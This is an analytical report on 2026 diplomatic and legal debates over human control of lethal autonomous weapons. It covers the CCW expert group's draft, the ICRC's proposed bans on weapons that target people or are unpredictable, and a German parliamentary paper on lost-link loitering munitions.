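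Finland's delegate unintentionally provided a good test of the difference between the old and new phrases. The delegate observed that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software can abort later than any operator could. For example, a munition might recognise a red cross on a vehicle in the last second and steer into a ditch. A government can count this feature as control under the new phrase without further argument, whereas under the old one it would have to connect the feature to a person. That is not very hard, since engineers put it there and a commander relied on it. The change of order therefore matters less than the heated debate suggests, unless a later treaty copies the phrase without the sentences around it.

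The more important dispute was over when a person has to judge. The August suggestions allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use would comply with the law. Israel wanted to remove this wording because it thought it might require a human determination for each use. Pakistan and Norway thought the wording required too little. Pakistan argued that a commander could satisfy it by making an honest determination before launch, regardless of how much the commander could then restrain the weapon. Norway pointed to the duty in Additional Protocol I to take constant care, which can require a new assessment when circumstances change.

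Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that an air-defence system has only seconds to act, which is too little time for an operator to intervene meaningfully. Finland wanted to delete the quoted phrase for a similar reason. Norway answered that the proposal did not call for constant control, but required that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one.

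Norway's version is the most convincing of these because it bases the need for intervention on the law rather than on the machine. Over open sea, four seconds may pass without any change that calls for a new judgement. In the desert case, the tank crew climbs out to surrender after forty minutes, which does call for a new judgement, but the commander cannot act on it because the munition cannot receive messages. In den Bosch revised the paragraph on 3 September as a compromise between all sides. At the preparatory meeting a week later, he said that the final text specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and that the purpose of that control and judgement is to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict.

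That last expression settled another dispute. The chair's August suggestions had required compliance with "international law, in particular" the law of war. Supporters valued that wording because it could include human rights law, but Israel wanted to name only the law of war. The group adopted a compromise that the United States had proposed and that already appeared in the CCW's preamble. It leaves governments free to disagree about whether human rights law applies in armed conflict.

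### The measures

The four measures in the July draft are the closest the text comes to instructions. They did not include thresholds such as a maximum flight time.

**A responsible chain of command.** Armed forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, and a person assesses the legal obligations. The December version also called for "due regard for ethical considerations". China objected that "responsible" is subjective, and Israel wanted to keep only the part about the chain of command. In den Bosch split the measure into two clauses on 3 September, putting the chain of command in the first and keeping the rest in the second.

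**Limits on effects.** Under this clause, the people responsible for the weapon limit the types of target and the duration and geographical scope of an operation. The December text also listed the number of autonomous engagements, but the August suggestions left this out. Denmark welcomed the omission, while Norway, Nigeria, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the words restored. Limiting the number of engagements makes no difference for a munition that destroys itself with its first strike, but a drone with eight missiles could carry out eight attacks within the same hour and valley. A limit of one would force the drone to wait for a new authorisation after each attack, which, as Norway said, keeps the results close to what the commander intended. On 3 September, In den Bosch described the clause as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report.

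**Changes to the mission.** The system may not materially change its own mission parameters without human involvement. The December text mentioned real-time machine learning, in which a weapon adjusts its behaviour to what it encounters. The August version required a human to execute or authorise the change. Belgium pointed out that this could be anyone, even an employee of the manufacturer, and asked that it be someone operating the system. The United States and China also had doubts about the measure, and Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war.

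**Deactivation.** Under the text, people can deactivate the weapon in good time, or the weapon destroys or disables itself. The United States objected that the law sets no general time limits on weapons. It proposed a duty to neutralise the weapon, to the extent feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. The CCW's protocol on mines has a similar rule.

A fifth limit was dropped before the last week. In the December draft, states were to restrict autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". That term was already looser than the 2024 wording, "military objectives by nature", because a lawyer could argue about whether a requisitioned bus is a military object. The July draft contained neither restriction, and the ICRC asked the group to restore the restriction to objectives by nature.

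Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though their details would vary with the case. Canada, Australia and Israel regarded them as examples from which a state chooses what the circumstances require. The August wording took neither side. Norway called it "quite clever", while Bangladesh objected that it risked turning safeguards into options. But the August wording did not weaken a firm duty on this point, because the December text had said only that states "should ensure" control through such measures.

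The American position was stricter than Israel's. The US delegate told the group on 1 September that using these weapons always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. The delegate considered it too weak to say that people "can" limit the effects, because the law requires them to do so. The delegate also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only where feasible. Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, could meet all these conditions if a recall link was not feasible.

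### Reviews, testing and explanation

The December text advised states to conduct legal reviews when they study, develop or acquire an autonomous weapon. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, complained on 31 August that the latest version copied the language of that treaty's Article 36. In den Bosch then amended the paragraph to allow for differing national obligations. Turkey said before adoption that paragraph 37 of the final text uses the word "must", which it takes to mean that each state conducts reviews as its own obligations require. "Must" is stronger than the December wording, but it may add nothing for a state with no duty to review weapons.

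The testing clauses in paragraphs 38 and 39 of the July draft were more demanding than those in the December text, which called for testing to include realistic simulations. The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also included traceability and explainability, which roughly mean that people can reconstruct what a system did and explain why. The December text did not include these last two requirements, although a 2024 version had similar ones. According to another United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed their introduction as a foundation for meaningful human control.

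Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war. In den Bosch kept them in the revision of 3 September and added an explanation of what they meant in this context. But he made a concession in the adjacent wording. The December text had asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The new version asked only that these *can* be understood, on the grounds that nobody can guarantee actual understanding. This was a step backwards for Article 36, which had already found the 2024 draft too weak on this point. An army could satisfy the new wording by providing a good manual, even if its operators had not read it, though separate provisions cover training.

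### Late changes and what the text is worth

Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of campaign groups, had warned on the first day of the session against weakening core concepts or removing whole sections "in the name of consensus". Afterwards, according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Austria complained that the negotiating group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria nevertheless called the shared understanding no minor feat and wanted to negotiate a treaty based on it.

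The record partly supports the complaint. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was removed on the second-to-last day, and Switzerland had said two days earlier that the practical measures had already shrunk, perhaps too far. But the restriction to military objects had been dropped by July, and "context-appropriate" had been cut from the main sentence by then. The text also gained the requirements on predictability and explanation between December and July, and the chair's reading of paragraph 25 closed a loophole that would have undermined the rest of the text.

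Turkey joined the consensus with a long statement for the record. It understood the references to control and human judgement to set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and not to require constant direct control. It said the "must" paragraphs reflect only obligations that each state already has, and that accepting them does not concede that they are customary law. Turkey also understood paragraph 36(d) to allow a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a person has authorised in advance, including to navigate and protect itself. It maintained that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

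Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) valued the same provisions very differently. The statement, which Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September and the organisation's website dates 4 September, named paragraph 36 among the key elements to keep because it recognises the need for human control and lists its components. The organisation urged states to adopt the draft as it was or in a stronger form, and wanted "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control". Its praise therefore applies to the July draft, including its limit on the number of engagements, and cannot be assumed to extend to the text of 4 September.

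Turkey is right about the document's legal force, since a report that leaves the nature of any instrument open cannot create a duty, but it is less convincing on the content. The ICRC told the group that the measures reflect existing military practice, but practice is not law, and no article of Additional Protocol I expressly forbids a weapon to rewrite its own mission. If states put 36(d) into a treaty, a lawyer could apply it without first working out what proportionality requires. Human Rights Watch's case for the paragraph depends on that step.

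## The Red Cross case for prohibiting unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people

The ICRC also wanted states to turn the expert group's draft into a treaty, but it thought the draft lacked two essential rules: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a limit restricting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The ICRC has no part in the CCW's decisions, but governments listen to it because it helped bring about the Geneva Conventions and promotes the law of war.

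On 18 November 2026, the third day of the Review Conference, the ICRC published a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), under a headline warning states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control". Its legal proposals do not depend on that phrase. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC wrote that human control should guide a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". It wants the treaty to contain more concrete rules. States would ban both weapons that target people and weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would restrict all others by target, place, duration and scale. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* described the same structure in 2021.

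On 25 August the ICRC's president and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, renewed a joint appeal they first made in 2023. According to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines choose human targets on their own. In the ICRC's published text, they said that negotiations had to begin now and that failing to act quickly would cost lives. The ICRC issued another statement by its president on 12 November and published its recommendations to the conference the next day.

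ICTJ also reports that the two organisations have not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. That can hardly be true of all autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that contains most of its legal argument, describes such weapons as already in use against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and under live supervision. Weapons that target people would depart from that practice.

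### Predictability as a condition of control

The law of war already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues from this rule to a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons in four steps:

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful. Machines can perform technical tasks for them, but the legal duties fall on commanders and combatants.
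2. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make this judgement at activation, and for every strike that might follow.
3. The user can do so only by predicting, with reasonable certainty, what will trigger the weapon and what each strike will do.
4. Some weapons make such predictions impossible, either by design or because of where and how someone uses them.

Activating one of these weapons, the ICRC concludes, is "tantamount to blind firing".

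The claim about activation relies on a contested view of what an attack is. Lawyers disagree about whether a drone that can strike eight times carries out one attack or eight, and whether an attack begins at launch or when the sensors find something. The ICRC counts each selection and engagement as a separate attack, and says that all of them begin at activation. This means an attack can begin before anyone knows its target, but activation is the last point at which a person must be involved, so a later starting point would leave the attack without a human judgement. The CCW's protocol on mines similarly applies several of its rules from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

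Control therefore requires predictability, because limits on area and time achieve little if the user does not know what the weapon will do within them. The ICRC wants users to understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely errors, including how darkness, bad weather or enemy deception might affect the weapon. Similarly, it says, the user of a satellite-guided bomb has to know that the enemy may be falsifying the satellite signals.

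The ICRC is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after launch and about complex swarms, whose members can together behave in ways that nobody programmed. It argues that a commander could hardly anticipate a swarm's effects because its performance can only be expressed as a probability distribution. This argument is weak, since artillery officers also work with probabilities when shells scatter around the aiming point, and the ICRC itself asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty". A better reason for concern is that a swarm that misclassifies an object may strike far from anything its user meant to hit, whereas a stray shell usually lands near a point that someone chose. But a rule against such errors would have to specify how rare they must be, and the ICRC gives no figure.

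Its summary of the ban also includes weapons that "incorporate machine learning", without limiting this to weapons that keep learning in the field. Read literally, this would make any munition with a trained image classifier suspect, even if its software never changes after testing. The detailed argument does not support such a broad reading.

A defender of these classifiers could argue that if a munition has reliably told tanks from buses in thousands of realistic trials, its user can predict the result without knowing how the software reaches it, and that soldiers cannot fully explain how they recognise a tank either. The ICRC's remarks on enemy deception suggest a reply: a test record is a good guide only to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones. A user who knows that the software relies on heat can foresee trouble from a stove under a tarpaulin,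 which the test score alone would not reveal. This is a good argument for requiring users to understand the software, but a less convincing one for requiring that someone be able to explain each individual output.

Other critics say that the ban is redundant because the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC concedes much of this. It says that rigorous national weapons reviews should already lead to many of the limits it proposes, but that governments disagree about what the existing rules require and a treaty would settle on one reading. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the ICRC told the expert group that the group's text should both clarify existing rules and add "specific measures that respond to the particular challenges" of these weapons. The ban on unpredictable weapons mostly clarifies existing rules. Paragraph 32 of the draft already covers much of what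 the ban would, but only for the use of such weapons.

### Weapons that target people

The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would go further, because it would cover weapons that work as their makers intended. In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed adding it as paragraph 35 bis. It would bar states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

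As with mines, the test is what triggers the weapon, regardless of who dies. A munition triggered by the shape of a tank would remain legal under this paragraph even though it kills the crew, just as the 1997 treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines. The paragraph also would not protect the tank crew in the desert who climb out to surrender, since the munition is still aiming at their tank.

The legal argument begins with the fact that a person's protection depends on conduct and intention, which can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the theft is for personal gain, the civilian remains protected, but if it is for the enemy, the civilian is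 a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts. In both cases, a sensor would detect only a person carrying weapons.

Surrender has no single agreed sign. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may look much like one about to shoulder it.

Wounded soldiers are also hard to recognise. They may lie still or thrash about in pain. They may also move towards the enemy's lines for medical help, which a weapon using a simple target profile could register as an advance.

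Soldiers misread such signs too, but they can look at the person before they shoot. The user of an autonomous weapon has to decide beforehand, without knowing who will trigger it. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. That does not mean every such use is already illegal, so the ban would be new law.

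Using these weapons in large numbers raises a further problem under the ban on **denial of quarter**, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A commander might release a hundred small drones over a trench, each of which attacks the first human shape it detects. If the first explosions wound several soldiers and the others throw down their weapons, the remaining drones will still attack both groups. The commander did not order these killings but could have expected them at launch. In the ICRC's view, such a use may violate the ban, depending on the circumstances.

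The working paper also considers dangers outside the battlefield. In policing, human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so officers must consider whether a warning or an arrest would be enough. A weapon that fires at whatever fits a profile cannot make that choice. The ICRC expects that governments that own anti-personnel autonomous weapons may use them in law enforcement, and that armed groups, criminals and terrorists may acquire or modify them. A group with enough autonomous drones would need far fewer people willing to kill than a group armed with rifles. These dangers arise once the weapons exist, which helps to explain why the proposed ban covers development as well as use.

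### Whether a machine should decide to kill

All of these arguments concern what weapons can do. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, separated the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" In his view, even a machine that applied the law perfectly might violate human dignity by holding the power of life and death over people. Guterres has called it "morally repugnant" for machines to select targets and take lives without human control, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

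The ICRC shares this objection but is not quite consistent about it. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 ICRC advocacy paper, says that these weapons effectively delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. In the position paper, the ICRC insists that a human always decides to carry out an attack, a point it needs to keep commanders responsible. The two statements are compatible if a person decides to attack and the machine determines who dies. The moral objection is then that people die because they fit a pattern, without anyone having considered them individually.

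But this is also true of many people killed by artillery fire, and of the crew of a tank that an autonomous munition finds. The moral argument is incomplete without a reason to treat a person who triggers the weapon differently from a person inside the object that triggers it. Neither the position paper, which sets ethics aside, nor the working paper gives one. The legal argument avoids this gap because a tank's status is much more stable than a person's.

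### Greater precision and defence against an infantry assault

Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to be more precise than soldiers and to make fewer mistakes. A machine does not panic, tire or take revenge, so it might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier would. The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often say this, and that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have instead brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". Those wars are poor evidence about autonomy, because the armies fighting them use many kinds of weapons and civilian deaths also depend on what commanders choose to bomb.

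The position paper provides a better answer. The ICRC objects to the weapon's selection of a target, whereas precision only helps the weapon hit the target it has selected. An accurate drone could still hit a soldier who is surrendering. This answer holds only as long as software is worse than soldiers at recognising surrender. The ICRC says that only humans can reliably assess the context, but that is partly a prediction about technology, and machine vision is improving quickly. A drone that spared everyone with raised hands would also tempt attackers to advance with raised hands. If engineers solved both problems, the case for the ban would depend mainly on the moral argument and the dangers of misuse.

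Defence against massed infantry is a harder case, such as when several hundred soldiers attack a small outpost at night and the defenders are too few to aim at all of them. Governments already accept autonomous defence against faster threats. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) points out that people cannot react in time to stop an anti-tank rocket, and that more than 30 countries had human-supervised autonomous defences. The ICRC's ban would not affect systems that fire at rockets and missiles. People on foot are also much slower. A soldier carrying equipment needs most of a minute to run 200 metres, which usually gives an operator time to decide.

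The number of attackers is a more serious difficulty than their speed, but the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon would help the defenders. If an officer sees the attackers and chooses that group, then on the chair's reading the weapon falls outside the definition and paragraph 35 bis does not cover it. The ordinary duty to spare anyone who surrenders would still apply. The ban would mainly stop defenders from leaving a gun unwatched to fire at whoever crosses a line. That option has real military value for an outpost whose cameras and radio links have failed. The ICRC allows for such losses, describing weapons treaties as a balance between military usefulness and humanitarian risk. It adds that the duty to take precautions may already require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if using one is feasible.

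### The civilian bus and the limits on other weapons

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supported a ban on targeting people but stressed that it would not be enough. Autonomous weapons that attack objects can also kill civilians, and the ICRC wants to reduce that risk by limiting their targets to military objectives by nature. To show why, the working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use.

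Suppose an army requisitions the bus at eight in the morning to take forty soldiers to the front. At half past eight, the enemy launches a munition programmed to search the district for two hours for the bus's shape, size and heat. The soldiers get off at nine. By half past nine the bus is back on its usual route with villagers on board, and the munition detects it at ten.

The bus was a military objective at launch because of its use. At ten it was a civilian object again, though its shape, size and heat had not changed. A tank would very probably have remained a military objective all morning.

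Limiting the search to ten minutes would make this error less likely, but the munition could still hit the wrong bus, because it recognises a type of vehicle and the town may own six identical buses. The ICRC makes the same point about utility trucks, since civilians may be fleeing in the same model that soldiers drive. Objects that an army only intends to use, such as a bridge that troops are about to cross, are even less suitable as targets, because the attacker has to work out the enemy's plans. If an operator follows the one bus with the soldiers inside and marks it for attack, the strike may be lawful, but a person has then selected the target.

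Armies could object that this restriction gives an enemy a reason to travel in civilian vans and pickup trucks, which would put other drivers of those models in more danger. An attacker could still strike such vehicles with any weapon that a person aims, so the drawback becomes serious only when jamming prevents an operator from aiming. Some vehicles are also harder to categorise than a bus or a tank. The ICRC lists tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships and military radars, but not, for instance, army lorries built on a commercial chassis.

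Restricting autonomous weapons to targeting tanks does not protect people who happen to be near one. The position paper therefore adds limits on duration, area, the number of engagements and deactivation, which resemble the measures in the July draft. It also proposes human supervision as far as feasible, and would allow the weapons to operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This last limit is by far the strictest, since it would keep autonomous weapons out of inhabited towns. The working paper proposed no treaty wording for it, perhaps because the ICRC was also urging states to preserve the draft they had.

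The limit on engagements follows from the ICRC's view that every strike is a separate attack. Some governments weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", so they could use the value of a large operation to justify a strike that causes heavy civilian harm for a minor target. The ICRC accepts this approach only for strikes that belong together, such as those on the radars of a single air-defence system. If munitions strike whatever tanks they detect, each strike must be proportionate by itself, and a commander can assess only a limited number of possible strikes in advance.

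The ICRC thinks that both the ban on targeting people and the "by nature" rule would work best if states agreed on them before armies develop the weapons. It cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers and an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets, which states could obey fully because nobody had fielded the weapons. With landmines, states tried restrictions in 1980 and tighter ones in 1996 before most of them chose a ban, and some military powers still will not give up their mines before their rivals do. Autonomous drones are probably more like mines than lasers in this respect, because armies already find them useful. The ICRC can say that its proposed rules match what most armies do now, but it also reports growing investment in swarms, loitering munitions and a wider range of targets, so current practice will support those rules less the longer states wait.

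## How much human control existing law requires: the German parliamentary paper

While the ICRC was asking states for new rules, researchers at the German parliament, the Bundestag, were working out how much human control over lethal autonomous weapons the existing rules require. They finished their 23-page paper, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), on 6 November, ten days before the Review Conference opened, but it became public only on 24 November, three days after the conference ended. By then a German tank brigade in Lithuania was testing loitering munitions that can reportedly finish an attack without a radio link, and some readers took the paper as a judgment on those weapons.

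Monroy (2026) reports in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* that Nicole Gohlke, a deputy leader of the Left Party's parliamentary group, commissioned the paper. The research service works for individual members, and a disclaimer on the paper states that the service's work does not represent the view of the Bundestag, its bodies or its administration. The paper is therefore expert advice to one opposition politician and is not binding.

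As the researchers restate her question, Gohlke asked what human control the law of war now requires over weapons with autonomous functions. She also asked when a person's part in the decision to use such a weapon amounts to control that is effective in practice and sufficient in law. The restated question does not mention loitering munitions.

### No fixed list of human decisions

The researchers start from the position that autonomous weapons do not in principle violate international law. An army that uses one has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as it has with any other weapon. The German government takes a similar view of armed unmanned systems in general. It told parliament that the legal requirements for using them are the same as for other weapons, according to the Bundestag's news summary of 16 November, *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter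 Systeme* (2026).

The researchers write that people can weigh some matters before an attack, but that letting a machine make the decisions that depend on the situation at the time raises ethical and legal concerns. They think autonomous weapons are limited in their ability to make complex legal assessments, though they also mention supporters' argument that the weapons are precise and fast.

The German parliamentary paper, as quoted by Wiegold (2026) in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, concludes that compliance with the law of war must be assured "in the result", whether a person or a machine decides on an attack. How much human intervention this takes depends mainly on the state of the technology and on what the particular weapon can do. The law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in, or to what extent.

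The researchers also say, in a passage Monroy quotes, that less human interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and infrastructure, than in a city. On this view, human control makes up for what the machine cannot do in a given place. A munition that homes in on radar signals might need no operator over the open ocean, where the only radars belong to enemy warships, but might need one near a port with civilian radars.

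This also means the requirement could shrink as machines improve. The paper's conclusion suggests that the law would require less human involvement if software could reliably recognise surrender. The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must make the legal judgement however good the machine is. Another part of the paper is closer to the ICRC's position. Monroy reports that the researchers see the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as addressed to the humans responsible, not the machine. If so, better software could help people fulfil those duties but could hardly take them over.

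The researchers probably used "in the result" to mean that people and software together have to satisfy every rule, however they divide the work. If they meant the outcome of each strike, they misstated the law, because proportionality does not depend on how a strike turns out.

The paper is strictest on target identification and selection. According to Monroy, the researchers call these critical functions that armies cannot currently use lawfully without human intervention, because deciding how a person or object becomes a legitimate target takes "a contextual understanding" that algorithms lack. The word "currently" makes this a judgement about technology, so it is consistent with the conclusion that the law itself prescribes no particular human role. But "human intervention" must include decisions that people make in advance. Otherwise the passage would imply that it is unlawful to use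 a ship's automatic gun that picks out incoming missiles over empty sea, a case where the researchers accept less human involvement.

The paper's introduction misleadingly describes the CCW as pursuing an approach that would ban autonomous weapons aimed directly at people. The ICRC proposes such a ban, and the footnote cites the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, but the expert group's July draft did not contain one.

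### Five criteria for effective control

The paper then discusses five criteria that others have proposed for putting human control into practice: information about the system and understanding of it, foreseeability, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, effective means of intervention, and the attribution of responsibility. These are more useful for finding out whether the people involved were able to ensure that an attack complied with the law than as a checklist. Given the paper's conclusion, a lawful attack does not have to meet all five.

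To understand a loitering munition, an operator who approves its strike on a tank needs to know how its software recognises tanks and what might fool it. This knowledge comes largely from the manufacturer. *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German government's answer of 1 April 2026 to questions from the far-right AfD party, says that the government influences the training of such software through its contracts. When the AfD asked whether manufacturers have to disclose their source code, the government replied only that its contracts provide for key technologies. An operator can do without the code, but the people who test the weapon and write its manual might need it.

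Foreseeability depends on the surroundings as well as the software. An operator may know exactly how the munition will behave towards the tank but not whether a bus is about to stop beside it.

An operator can meet the third criterion without meeting the fourth. Someone with live video and an abort button can monitor the munition and intervene, but if the video arrives several seconds late, or the same person is watching six munitions, the intervention may come too late to make a difference. Wiegold writes that a person currently supervises how the German munitions detect and assign targets, although the software does much of the work and the operator only confirms its steps. This arrangement seems to meet the third criterion. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what the operator can see and how much time they have to think.

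The last criterion requires that someone can be held responsible for the attack. The AfD asked the government who bears responsibility under international law if a software error leads an autonomous system to attack civilian targets. The government answered that it could assess this only in a concrete case. A court would probably agree, but a brigade has to assign responsibilities before it launches an attack.

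When the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer monitor the munition or intervene. The researchers do not conclude that every attack that continues after that point is unlawful, as it would be if all five criteria were compulsory.

### When the data link fails

Jamming is a main reason armies want autonomy. Marischka, who writes for a German research group critical of the military, notes that the radio link between a drone and its operator is easy to disrupt, especially at close range, and that developers increasingly respond by letting drones identify and attack targets on their own.

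According to the passage that Wiegold quotes, the researchers think that losing the ability to intervene or abort does not in itself defeat the principle of human control. They go on to report several conditions:

- The weapon must not work from a generalised target profile. The operation has to remain limited to a specific target that people identified beforehand.
- The radius and the period in which the weapon acts alone must be extremely small.
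- The weapon must reliably deactivate itself or return to base when its time runs out or it leaves the area.
- Its behaviour must remain predictable if a sensor fails, something interferes with it or conditions change unexpectedly.

People must also be able to predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area, and to establish beforehand with sufficient probability that the operation will comply with the law of war. Under these conditions, autonomous use without continuous supervision is conceivable in principle.

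Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a tank at the edge of a forest and an officer approves an attack on it. Jamming cuts the link while the munition is on its way. If the tank has not moved, the software only has to recognise a vehicle at a known spot. But if the tank drives off at 30 kilometres an hour, after two minutes it could be anywhere within one kilometre of that spot, an area of about three square kilometres. After ten minutes, the radius is five kilometres and the area almost 80 square kilometres.

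The larger circle may well contain a second tank of the same model, and the munition's sensors might not be able to tell the two apart. The officer chose a specific tank, but in practice the munition would be searching for any tank of that model. The first condition therefore depends on the second, because a munition can be limited to a particular vehicle only if it searches a small area for a short time.

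The timing of the link failure matters for the same reason. By their makers' figures, the German HX-2 has a range of up to 100 kilometres and the Virtus about 130, according to InternetUA's *Зі штучним інтелектом. Німецька армія випробовувала у Литві два нові види безпілотників-камікадзе* (2026). A munition flying at 200 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. If the enemy jams it ten seconds before impact, very little can change in the time left, and an army could reasonably let it continue. If the jamming starts just after launch, the officer's information may be half an hour old when the munition arrives, so the army could reasonably make it abort.

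Strict limits make it less likely that anyone will need to intervene after the link fails, but they do not restore the officer's ability to do so. If a family fleeing the fighting stops its car beside the tank a minute after the link fails, the officer could see this through the reconnaissance drone and still be unable to call off the attack. The duty to call it off would not apply, because it holds only where doing so is feasible.

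This may be why the researchers are cautious about where an army could use such weapons. According to *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen*, a news agency report in Unternehmen-Heute that draws on the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the researchers consider attacks without a data link possible only to a very limited extent, such as in remote desert areas or on the high seas.

The researchers present most of the conditions as demands made by others, using the German verb form for reported speech. They do not assert that existing law contains an "extremely" small time limit. A commander who ignored the conditions would not automatically break the law, but would find it much harder to show that the attack was foreseeable and the precautions adequate.

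The researchers add that a partly autonomous weapon that loses contact with its user usually crashes or destroys itself, depending on how it is programmed. An army can avoid the problem by programming its weapons to do this, but an enemy with a good jammer could then stop many of its attacks.

### Swarms

The paper discusses drone swarms only on its last page. In a swarm, many drones coordinate their movements or divide tasks among themselves. Marischka reports that the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, has already tested swarm control with many small drones that found the best positions for themselves.

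The lost-link conditions are a reasonable starting point for swarms too. As with the salvo at the tanks in the orchard, the operation is still limited to specific targets if an officer selects the group and the drones only divide it among themselves. That limit is harder to keep if the drones can reassign themselves. If one drone finds its tank already burning and moves on to a similar vehicle that nobody has approved, the swarm has made a new selection, even though each drone still follows the same rules.

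A swarm can also lose contact with its operator while its drones stay linked to one another. The drones might go on sharing what they see and redirecting one another, so they would remain effective as a group after the only person able to stop them could no longer do so. Limits on time and area would restrain such a swarm, but it would probably also need a limit on the number of strikes, as the ICRC wants, and a rule that no drone may replace an approved target with another.

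Even if every link works, nobody can monitor thirty video feeds at once. In practice, the operator would supervise the swarm's settings and respond to its alerts, which is weaker control than watching one munition approach one tank. In its questions in the spring, the AfD described swarms as a case in which significant human control is no longer possible, and asked whether Germany's ability to defend against them would suffer. The government saw no such danger and said that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in line with the applicable laws and rules of engagement. It did not explain how a person would control a swarm.

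### The munitions tested in Lithuania

The dispute over the paper concerns two German loitering munitions, the HX-2, made by Helsing, and the Virtus, made by its competitor Stark. Wiegold (2026) reports in *Bundeswehr testet taktischen Einsatz von Kamikaze-Drohnen an der NATO-Nordostflanke* that Panzerbrigade 45, the German brigade in Lithuania, was trying out about 100 of them at the Rūdninkai training area, near the border with Belarus. The army had replaced the warheads with plaster for most flights. Hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the army had already tested both weapons with live warheads, the Virtus in late August and the HX-2 in the week before the Geneva conference.

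In the exercise Monroy describes, reconnaissance drones supplied the target data, and the munitions circled over the area before diving onto tanks. AI reportedly helps to detect the targets and assign them to the munitions. According to InternetUA, Helsing says the HX-2's onboard software can recognise, track and re-identify targets when communications deteriorate. InternetUA also says that people keep control of the critical decisions in both systems. Monroy considers it unclear how far the weapons would act on their own in combat. The Bundeswehr is spending several billion euros on munitions from Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall.

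Monroy and Gohlke read the paper as a warning. Monroy writes in the headline that the parliament's experts see autonomous functions as "incompatible" with international law, and concludes in the article that the German drones fly in a legal grey area. Gohlke says that anyone who orders large numbers of drones able to attack without a radio link knowingly accepts breaches of international law. She has called on the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, to disclose whether real human control is possible up to impact.

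Thomas Wiegold, a defence journalist, thinks the paper makes the munitions look comparatively unproblematic. He points out that it deals with autonomous weapons in general, so it cannot be a specific opinion on these purchases. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich who once served as an expert in the Geneva talks, told him the lost-link passage makes clear that the munitions raise no control problem when used correctly. Wiegold discloses that he and Sauer co-host a podcast.

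Several passages support the warning. The researchers doubt that algorithms can supply the contextual understanding that target selection requires, and they allow attacks without a data link only within narrow limits. According to the agency report, they also say that starting an operation and defining the target is not sufficient control. The last point is the most difficult for the army, because an operator can do no more than launch a munition at a defined target if jamming begins early in the flight.

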